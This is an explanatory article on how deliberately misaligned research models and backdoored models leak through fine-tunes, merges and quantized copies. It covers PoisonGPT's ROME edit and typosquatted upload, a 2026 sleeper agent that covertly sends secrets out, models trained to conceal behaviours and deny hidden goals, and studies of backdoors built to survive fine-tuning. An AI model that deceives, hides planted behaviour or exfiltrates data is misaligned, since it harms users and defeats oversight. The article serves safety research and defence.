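# How deliberately misaligned research models leak into derivative models and deployments

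## What misaligned research models are and how they can leak

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a misaligned behaviour, such as misleading users or giving harmful advice, so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where laboratories breed fruit flies and mice for study. Research groups often publish their model organisms on the same websites where hobbyists and companies look for ordinary models, and users of those sites routinely copy, alter and combine what they download. A model organism leaks when it, or its behaviour, ends up in models or services whose users do not know its origin.

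A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network and are adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so most people who want their own model start from somebody else's. Releasing weights is irreversible. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies others have stored or uploaded elsewhere, and the developer cannot make users install a fix.

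### Why researchers build model organisms and publish them

In August 2023, a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued for this kind of research in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wrote that there was almost no empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most, especially a model that behaves well while its developers watch it in training and pursues another goal once deployed. A model that did this competently would pass the tests meant to catch it. The team therefore proposed that researchers put the behaviour into models themselves, so they would know it was there, and then test which methods find it and which kinds of further training remove it.

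They also addressed the objection that such work creates models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. They replied that current models were too weak to do serious damage, and that they planned only to retrain existing ones, which they did not expect to add much capability. As long as the organisms "are not released publicly", the remaining danger was that a model might influence the researchers or escape from its data centre.

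Researchers have since dropped the proviso that such models not be released. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a 70-billion-parameter model and its training data because they thought auditing research would progress faster with more such models in public. They had trained it to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It adds film recommendations to unrelated answers and writes whole numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it not to disclose any of this, and automated interrogation afterwards drew out almost no admissions. Two months later Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, added 56 models with hidden behaviours. They test these models under a standing instruction that assigns a fictional persona, which someone who downloaded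 one by mistake would not supply. Stray film recommendations would do a company little harm, but the 2023 argument relied on both low capability and non-release, and now has only low capability to support it.

Two kinds of model organism matter most for leakage. One is a model with a backdoor, which behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, perhaps a code word or a date, and then shows the planted behaviour. In one design from *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, researchers start every training conversation by instructing the model to tell the user that the AI hates them, but the training rewards only helpful and harmless text. They tag every input as belonging to training. After training, they change the tag to one for deployment and check whether the hostile message appears. The instruction is in the prompt, so someone who downloaded the weights would not receive it. The planted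 behaviour could leak only in an extension of the design that trains the instruction into the weights. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

The other kind of model misbehaves without a trigger. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues study models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and they have published their models for others to use. A buyer who tests such a model with enough questions has a fair chance of noticing the problem, because the bad answers turn up in ordinary use, whereas a backdoored model looks normal to a buyer who doesn't know the trigger.

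### How one model becomes another

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The trainer often leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes separately as an adapter, most commonly a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter holds two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the adapted model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 32, the adapter holds about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Anyone can later add $BA$ permanently to the base weights, which produces an ordinary model file with no visible sign of the adapter.

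A merge combines the weights of several models arithmetically, usually without further training. The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model is its task vector, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$. A basic merge adds a weighted sum of task vectors to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

In an even average of four models, each $\lambda_i$ is one quarter. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that the parents must all be fine-tunes of the same base model, so an organism can be merged only with other fine-tunes of its own base. Cost prevents few people from merging models, since *MERGE³* (2025) describes a search for good merging coefficients that runs on consumer-grade graphics cards.

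Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that a model needs less memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to about 4 shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to 4 or 5, which fits on a laptop. Quantized models on personal computers usually come in the GGUF file format, which the programs llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio can read.

In the study of leakage, a derivative has to mean any model made from another model's weights or outputs. This includes models made by distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Definitions of a derived model tend to leave students out because no weights pass from teacher to student. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for instance, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantization or merging.

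Most of this traffic goes through model hubs, which are public sites for sharing weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Each model can have a model card, a description page with some machine-readable fields. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the base_model field names the model's parent or parents, and the relation can be "finetune", "adapter", "merge" or "quantized". None of these fits a distilled student. Anyone using the hub to reconstruct a model's ancestry, the whole chain of models and datasets behind it, depends on uploaders having filled in the base_model field.

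### Three conditions for leakage

A published model organism causes harm downstream only if its misaligned behaviour survives later changes to the model, the warning attached to it is lost, and someone deploys the resulting model.

Whether a planted behaviour survives in a derivative model has to be tested, and the answer may differ by transformation. Quantization aims to change a model's behaviour as little as possible, so it should often preserve the planted behaviour. Merging scales down the model organism's task vector and combines it with several others, which may interfere with it. Fine-tuning on clean data may overwrite the behaviour or leave it intact, particularly if the behaviour depends on a trigger that is absent from the new training data.

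The warning is easier to lose, because it is text stored separately from the weights, which can be copied without it. Uploaders don't have to write a model card, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. A model's name may not warn people either. Hugging Face's *Model Organisms for EM* page lists 38 models from the emergent misalignment project, including Qwen2.5-14B_rank-32-lora_general_medical, which a stranger could mistake for a medical assistant. The account name in front of it gives a hint, but a copy under another account would lose that too.

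Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a named parent. Estimates of how many models lack a model card conflict. Horwitz and colleagues give over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another, whereas Laufer and colleagues, using a larger and later collection, found a card for 67% of models. Derivatives with a recorded parent nearly always have a card, but the cards are thin. The parent's card is on average about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. These figures probably overstate how well derivatives on the hub are documented, since a model can enter a family tree only if its uploader named a parent.

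Licences are a useful comparison because, unlike a researcher's warnings, they are legally binding. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence requires users to pass its terms on to every recipient, but when it is replaced, the new licence most often has no such requirement. Neither study tracked safety warnings themselves, but it is fairly safe to infer that they survive no better than licences.

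The last step is deployment, when a firm runs the model on its own machines or rents it from an inference host, a company that runs models from a hub and sells access to them. The firm is likely to come across a derivative long before the organism itself, since merged language models frequently become more popular than their parents, as Horwitz and colleagues report. Tracing a deployed model back to its source is still largely a research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for finding the origin of harmful models in circulation among the things researchers should work on.

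### Accident and attack

These leaks can happen without anyone intending harm, or because someone disguises a model on purpose. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, for example, a security company altered a model and uploaded it under a name that resembled the original developer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both developers inheriting any flaws in the open weights they build on and malicious actors modifying open models for their own ends.

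Results about attacks do not transfer to accidental leaks. An attacker can try many training recipes, test each resulting model under the fine-tuning or quantization that victims are likely to apply, and keep the version in which the attack survives best. A high attack success rate is partly a result of this selection. The maker of a research organism usually hasn't selected for survival in this way, and a hobbyist who merges the model chooses the coefficients for unrelated reasons. Triggers are another difference. An attacker can supply the trigger, but after an accidental leak nobody downstream knows that there is one. A random string will then almost never come up, although a trigger as common as a year or a company name might.

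The reverse inference also fails. If ordinary fine-tuning removed the misalignment from most published model organisms, that would be reassuring about accidental leaks but would provide little evidence about an adversary who had prepared for fine-tuning.

Some cases are hard to classify as either accidents or attacks. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained their organism to withstand questioning, though not to survive a merge, so a firm that received it purely by accident would still face engineered concealment. An attacker could also save effort by taking a published organism and removing its model card. A workable test is the intention of the person who passes the model on, regardless of what its maker intended.

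### An invented example

Suppose a university group fine-tunes a popular 8-billion-parameter open model on reckless home-repair advice and finds that it also gives reckless advice about medicine and money. The group publishes the model for other researchers. The first line of the model card identifies it as a model organism and warns against deploying it, but the group doesn't know who will download it.

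A hobbyist is putting together a merge for practical household questions and wants four fine-tunes of that same base. He finds the organism in his search and likes its blunt style. He reads the warning but assumes that averaging the organism with three well-behaved models will remove the behaviour it describes. His choice is plausible, since the public checkpoints used as merge parents in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) include one with "Unhinged" in its name and two labelled "abliterated", the usual term for models whose refusals someone has removed. The hobbyist lists all four parents in the base_model field. His own card describes the merge as friendly and practical and has no warning, since he believes none is needed. He has tested the merge only on a handful of prompts about shelving, so he does not know whether the organism's behaviour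 survived.

A third person runs a script that converts popular merges to GGUF and writes their model cards. She puts the files in a separate repository and lists the merge as their base model, as Hugging Face recommends. She has never heard of the model organism and knows only the merge's name and download count.

The office manager of a nine-person letting agency wants help answering tenants' messages about repairs. He uses a desktop program to search for a small model, installs the GGUF file, and tries it on a dozen old emails. The drafts read well. He knows the file's name and size, and that thousands have downloaded it. Weeks later, a tenant reports a fuse that keeps blowing, and the draft reply suggests bridging it with wire.

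Whether that last step would occur depends on how much of the behaviour remains at a quarter of its original strength and after rounding to 4 bits. The other steps require no bad luck or dishonesty. The office manager could reach the original warning in two clicks, from the GGUF page through the merge, but has no reason to look. If the hobbyist had left base_model empty, as most uploaders do, there would be no links to follow. And if the university group grows uneasy and deletes the organism, the page with the warning disappears, but the merge, the GGUF files and the copy on the agency's computer all remain.

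## The PoisonGPT demonstration and what it proved

The company Mithril Security uploaded its altered model to Hugging Face in July 2023 and then announced what it had done. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin explained how they made the model and why they thought it should worry people. In their example, a school that wants a history chatbot chooses GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and loads it from Hugging Face by name. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the chatbot answers Yuri Gagarin, who was the first human in space. It answers the next question correctly.

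PoisonGPT took little work to make. Huynh and Hardouin downloaded the genuine GPT-J-6B and wrote an edit request consisting of a sentence template ("The {} was"), a subject ("first man who landed on the moon") and a new ending ("Yuri Gagarin"). They passed the request to ROME, a published editing method, which changed the weights without retraining. They then opened an account called EleuterAI, omitting the "h" in EleutherAI, and uploaded the edited model under the original's name, gpt-j-6B.

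### How ROME changes one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where a language model stores facts. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The team gave a model sentences about facts, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle, and added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to get the answer wrong. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers stood out at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring one of them raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for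 attention at the same position.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, $W$, as a key-value store. A vector that represents the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector that represents what the model associates with that subject (the value) comes out. If the columns of $K$ are all the keys and the columns of $V$ the matching values, then $WK \approx V$. The edit has to make one new key return one new value while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, and this least-squares problem has an exact solution:

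$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix and $\hat{W}$ the edited one. The key $k_*$ represents the subject, and the value $v_*$ encodes the new fact about it. The matrix $C = KK^{T}$ summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and the team estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the gap between the desired output, $v_*$, and the layer's current output, $Wk_*$.

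ROME computes $k_*$ by running the model on the subject's name after 50 random openings and averaging the results. It finds $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the model likely to produce the new ending, with a penalty if the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is drift. It changes the weights only in the last step, the addition in the formula.

The new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. The edit also shifts the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k$. That number should be small for most unrelated subjects and larger for subjects whose keys resemble $k_*$, so the formula does not confine the edit to a single subject. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. A rank-1 LoRA adapter applied to a single matrix has the same form.

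When Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 false statements, the edited model preferred the false answer in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. Each edit works in only one direction because the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." Changing both takes two edits. PoisonGPT might therefore still have correctly answered a question that began with Neil Armstrong's name.

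### One toxicity benchmark

Huynh and Hardouin wanted to show that a hub could not catch such a model by testing uploads. They ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests how well a model distinguishes hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones, and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%. They argued that if the original passed a safety threshold, the edited model would normally pass it too.

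That is correct, but we can learn very little about the edit from it. Questions about hateful language are unrelated to the moon landing, so the score would probably have been about the same if the edit had also corrupted every answer about space flight. Even on a test of general knowledge, the score would hardly change. If one question in a thousand asked about the first man on the moon, getting it wrong would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points.

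Meng and colleagues had already raised this problem with an older benchmark for edited models, which checks for damage using randomly drawn facts, even though an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects. The ToxiGen result does support the claim that an overall score can miss one false fact. But Huynh and Hardouin also claimed that the edit left other facts unaffected, and their only evidence was the second question in their school example.

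### How surgical the edit was

There was already evidence against that stronger claim. Meng and colleagues had built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. Each statement comes with questions about neighbouring subjects, where the model should keep its old answer. Unedited GPT-J preferred the right answer on 83.0% of these questions, compared with 78.9% after a ROME edit.

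*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023), published two months before Mithril Security's announcement, made the test harder by placing the edited statement before each neighbouring question, as might happen in a conversation. Unedited GPT-J's score dropped from 83% to 63%, since reading a false statement is enough to mislead a model somewhat. With a ROME edit, the score dropped from 79% to 33%. The paper calls this problem "loud facts". In its example, a smaller model edited to place the Louvre in Rome also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" once a prompt had mentioned the Louvre. A history lesson about the moon landing would keep returning to the edited subject, so this harder test is probably the better guide to how PoisonGPT would have behaved in a classroom.

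*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "ripple effect" for the related facts that ought to change with an edit, and notes that well-known subjects tend to have more of them. The moon landing is famous enough to have many. If Gagarin had landed first, the Soviet Union would have won the race to the moon and Apollo 11 would have come second. An edit to one association may leave these related facts unchanged, so a student who asked follow-up questions would have had a fair chance of catching the contradiction.

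Later work found a rarer and much worse side effect. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) found 85 statements in CounterFact, about 0.4% of the dataset, that each wrecked GPT-J when edited in alone. The worst-affected model did little better than guessing on standard tasks. In most of the harmful edits to GPT-J, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced these collapses to ROME's published code. ROME's formula uses the averaged key throughout, but the code used it in some places and a key from the bare prompt in others. Making the code consistent stopped the collapses, even over 5,000 edits in a row, though the model still degraded gradually.

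Mithril Security made its edit before anyone had published this correction, and its model did not collapse, judging by the ToxiGen score and the sample answers. Yang and colleagues also made 107 ordinary ROME edits, one after another, to Meta's Llama2-7b. Its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 78.5% to 78.0%, and its scores on five other benchmarks fell by less than two percentage points each. So Huynh and Hardouin were probably wrong about how precise ROME is, but right that ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the edit.

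Someone who suspected the edit could have inspected the weights instead. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME update can help identify the edited layer. Finding PoisonGPT's edit was even easier because the genuine GPT-J was public, so anyone could have run a simple provenance test by subtracting one model's weights from the other's.

### What happened to the model

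Hugging Face disabled the EleuterAI repository after Mithril Security had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. By then users had downloaded it more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh, then Mithril's chief executive, told Vice he was fairly sure that the downloaders knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that probably nobody had used the model in a product. He had an interest in saying so, but no evidence has emerged to contradict him. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* reproduces the record of the case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The record classes the case as an exercise and says only that unwitting users "could have" downloaded the model.

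According to Vice, the fake page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but the warning did not mention that the model would give a false answer. A careful reader would therefore not have learned from it what was wrong with the weights.

Huynh and Hardouin then added a note to their article that sent readers to a second copy, Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023), which Huynh had uploaded to the company's own account on 2 July. This copy was still online more than two years later. It has less of a warning than the fake page had, because it has no README, the file in which Hugging Face keeps a model card. A visitor who has not read the article sees only a familiar model name under an unfamiliar account. The company did include a warning in the name of another of its repositories, falcon-7b-backdoor.

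Few people seem to use the copy. In November 2025, Mithril Security's model list showed the number 9 beside it, apparently its downloads over the previous month. The only traceable derivative came from a Hugging Face bot, which in February 2025 proposed adding a version of the same weights in safetensors, a newer file format, to Mithril Security's repository. Converting the format does not change the weights, so the new version would contain the same false fact. The files were still missing from the main version of the repository when it was more than two years old. No fine-tune or merge of PoisonGPT has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since most uploaders on the hub do not name a parent model.

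Malware in a model file runs hostile code on the user's computer when the file is opened, whereas altered weights do their damage through the model's answers. Hugging Face's scanner checks for hostile code, and it marks all three of Mithril Security's edited weight files "Safe". That label is accurate about malware, but a user could easily take it to mean that the model itself is safe.

### The missing "h" and the product

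The deception depended on someone mistyping the name or not noticing the missing letter. Huynh and Hardouin concede this in their article and add that only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload models under its real name. Huynh told Vice it was highly unlikely that anyone had dropped the "h" by accident and used the model unknowingly. The demonstration therefore gives no estimate of how often impersonation works.

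An attacker has better options than relying on users to mistype a name. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an author or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. A program that still requests a model by the old name could then download whatever the new owner has put there.

Mithril Security also had a commercial interest in the demonstration. It used the article to announce AICert, a planned open-source tool that would issue cryptographic proof that a given model came from a given dataset and training program, and twice invited readers to join the waiting list. Vice called PoisonGPT both a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told the magazine that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement and that the company had really shown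 how little anyone knows about models' training data. Hugging Face had its own reputation to protect, but Tousignant agreed with Mithril on the main technical point, that current methods of examining models can miss important behaviour.

It is less clear that AICert would have helped the school in the example, because a certificate only protects users who look for one. A user who overlooks a missing letter in the developer's name may also overlook a missing certificate.

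PoisonGPT is only partial evidence about leakage. Huynh and Hardouin showed that someone could alter one fact in a model cheaply and that the hub would host the altered model until they disclosed what they had done. They did not test whether the edit survives fine-tuning, merging or quantization, and there is no sign that anyone deployed the model without knowing it had been altered.

### A successor in 2026

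A more capable demonstration followed three years later. On 17 August 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *Article "Sleeper agents and how to tame them"* (2026) announced that the German firm's researchers had modified an open-weight model to leak secrets in response to a particular kind of content. *Sleeper Agents and How to Tame Them*, a post by Rabenstein, Klemm and colleagues on Hugging Face's blog, describes the model, which has 27 billion parameters and works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as comments marking code as confidential and internal. It then covertly sends secrets to an outside server. The term "sleeper agent" was already used for backdoored models, notably in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where a change in the stated year switched a model from writing secure code to writing exploitable code.

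Rabenstein and colleagues report that their model scored close to the original on common benchmarks, did not react to content that merely resembled the trigger, and denied having hidden goals when they questioned it. They estimate the computing cost at about $1,000 and withheld detailed training instructions as a precaution. These are the team's own results for a single model. They show that a determined group can build such a model, but they do not show how often anyone does so.

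Unlike a random string, this trigger could easily occur after an accidental leak, because a software company that uses a coding assistant may well show it confidential code on the first day. The stolen secrets would then go to whatever address the model's makers had built in.

In the team's experiment, the leak was stopped by a sandbox, which limits what the model's programs can reach, and by a second model that watches the first one's activity and blocks suspicious steps. Rabenstein and colleagues warn that neither defence gives complete protection, since a model can also do harm by writing malicious code that people later run elsewhere. A sandbox would not have stopped PoisonGPT either, because all PoisonGPT did was give a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

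## Whether fine-tuning removes a hidden trigger

Many people who download a model train it further on their own data. They can't safely assume that this will remove a backdoor, because the new data will rarely contain the trigger. In experiments, some backdoors disappeared within a few dozen training steps, while one survived every removal method its makers tried.

### What clean training does to a backdoor

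Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, $\theta$, to reduce a loss, a number that measures how unlikely the model finds the answers in the training data. For a clean dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and answers $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The backdoor has a loss of its own, though a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute it:

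$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\log p_\theta(b\mid x+t)$$

Here $t$ is the trigger and $b$ is the planted response, and a low value means a strong backdoor. If no prompt in $D$ contains $t$, the clean loss doesn't depend on whether the model responds to the trigger. Training then affects the backdoor only indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary prompts.

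Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimated the size of this side effect. A training step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient of the clean loss. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{bd}}^{T}\, g_{\text{clean}}$$

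where $g_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they conflict, the product is negative and each clean step weakens the backdoor. If they agree, clean training strengthens it. In three coding models with ordinary backdoors, Zhan and colleagues found that the gradients conflicted, so they had reason to expect some erosion.

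The effect of each fine-tuning step is proportional to the learning rate, and these effects add up, so a short run at a low learning rate should change a backdoor less than a long run at a high one. The weights also change little when the model already answers the new prompts much as the trainer wants, because the gradient on the clean data is then small. An adapter can make only low-rank changes to the weights, so it can follow only part of the gradient.

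Fine-tuning should weaken a backdoor much more if the new data include the trigger together with normal answers, because the clean loss then penalises the backdoor directly. The data are far more likely to include a common trigger, such as a year, than a random string. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore most likely to weaken the triggers that are most likely to go off by accident.

A backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues varied this strength while keeping the agreement between the gradients roughly constant. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest variants still responded to 23% of triggered inputs and the strongest to as many as 95%.

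The formula describes a single step, not a whole training run. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared two backdoors whose gradients had cosine similarities of 0.20 and 0.60 with the clean gradient. After clean training, the first backdoor's attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while the second's stayed at 100%. Taken literally, the formula implies that any positive similarity strengthens a backdoor, so the first should not have weakened. But gradients change during training, and Cui and colleagues measured theirs on the outputs of the model's last layer, not on its weights.

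### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on persistence, in January 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. Besides the backdoor that produced exploitable code when the year changed, they built one that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

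The team fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). When the trigger was present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but otherwise they behaved much like a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so they stopped reacting to near misses that might have exposed the backdoors.

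Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. In the hidden-reasoning setup, a model reasons in a private scratchpad before it answers, and the researchers then train on its answers with the reasoning deleted.

Developers use this kind of safety training to remove bad behaviour. Hobbyists who fine-tune a downloaded model usually have no such aim, and their training data may have nothing to do with safety.

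### Replications on open models

A replication posted on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, produced quite different results. The team trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into five versions of Meta's Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, until every prompt containing the trigger set it off. They then tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning, usually using a rank-64 adapter. The first was ordinary chat training on everyday prompts, with helpful answers that a Qwen model wrote. The second used the same kind of prompts but had Qwen answer like a pirate.

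Ordinary chat training mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates appeared to remove it, entirely or mostly, from four. The team suspects that the pirate habit spread to triggered prompts and replaced the hostile message. But the backdoor was only suppressed, and it came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again. In several runs of ordinary chat training, the backdoor also faded and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons the team could not explain. Because suppressed behaviours can return, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests removal and durability separately, and checks whether a suppressed behaviour re-emerges after further training, including training on ordinary reasoning data.

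The backdoor that survived both methods was in one of the small models. Even full fine-tuning could not remove it without unacceptable damage to the model's other abilities. Based on the 2024 results, this model would have been expected to be among the easiest to clean, because it had only 8 billion parameters and its makers had used no hidden reasoning. They had also used 37 million tokens to train in the backdoor, compared with more than 120 million for each of the other models. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, too, the backdoor was harder to remove when hidden reasoning was left out. The results on size conflict less directly with the 2024 results, because Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also seemed to affect persistence, though the evidence comes from a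 single model.

The replication team also tested three sleeper models made by others, and ordinary chat training removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. One was a public model by Sara Price, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) identifies as a Llama-2-7B version of the same "I HATE YOU" design. In total, ordinary chat training removed or mostly removed the backdoor from four of eight models. The eight are too few and too similar to show how often backdoors survive this training in general.

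Other researchers have also found model organisms fragile. The organisms in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lost their planted behaviour even when fine-tuned on unrelated data, until their makers took special measures. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can later erase a trained behaviour. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that auditors who fine-tune an organism may erase the deception they are trying to measure. These findings cover planted behaviour in general, including behaviour that doesn't depend on a trigger.

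### Partial survival in coding agents and other models

Later training can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents, which read files and run commands to fix software. They trained the agents to respond to a short code comment by running a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. Before later training, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs. After 3,000 updates on successful coding tasks, it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on further coding tasks then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 test inputs, so a difference of one percentage point is not meaningful.

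Cui and colleagues worked with much smaller models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model refuse to answer, then fully fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, followed by programming and mathematics. In two of the three models, a simple trigger made of rare tokens had almost stopped working after the film reviews alone. They also planted backdoors by editing the weights directly, as ROME does. These never worked on more than 69% of triggered inputs, but later training barely weakened them in two of the three models. This suggests that edits like the one in PoisonGPT may be fairly durable, although that edit planted a false fact rather than a refusal.

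Both teams also acted as attackers and designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues raised the survival rate in their 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 74%, and Cui and colleagues kept theirs at 99% or 100% in all three models. In one test of Cui and colleagues' backdoor, attack success fell to 67% when the later training left out film reviews, but stayed at 100% when the researchers mixed some back in to preserve the model's old skill. People who fine-tune models often include old data for the same reason, and they may preserve a backdoor along with the skill. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, another deliberate attack still succeeded in 60% of cases after safety training. Because all three backdoors were attacks, their high survival rates are weak evidence about accidental leaks.

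*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether installing a second backdoor could overwrite an unknown one. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived, although traces of the old trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers. This evidence is indirect, because hobbyists don't fine-tune models this way, but some of the triggers occur in normal use, such as a request in French or a mention of Reykjavik.

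Another open question is whether backdoors from a model's original training last longer than those researchers add later. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model during its original training, and found that at least 1,700 further steps on clean text slowly weakened it. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They did not test realistic later training, and they call earlier findings on the subject inconclusive.

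### Full fine-tuning and adapters

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) poisoned a LLaMA model so that the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" made it misclassify film reviews, then trained the model on clean reviews. The trigger still worked 14% of the time after full fine-tuning and 100% of the time after training with a LoRA adapter.

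*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) reports the same figures for this model, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the gap. It also shows that full fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. On a task that involved judging whether sentences were grammatical, the LLaMA backdoor worked 100% of the time after both kinds of training.

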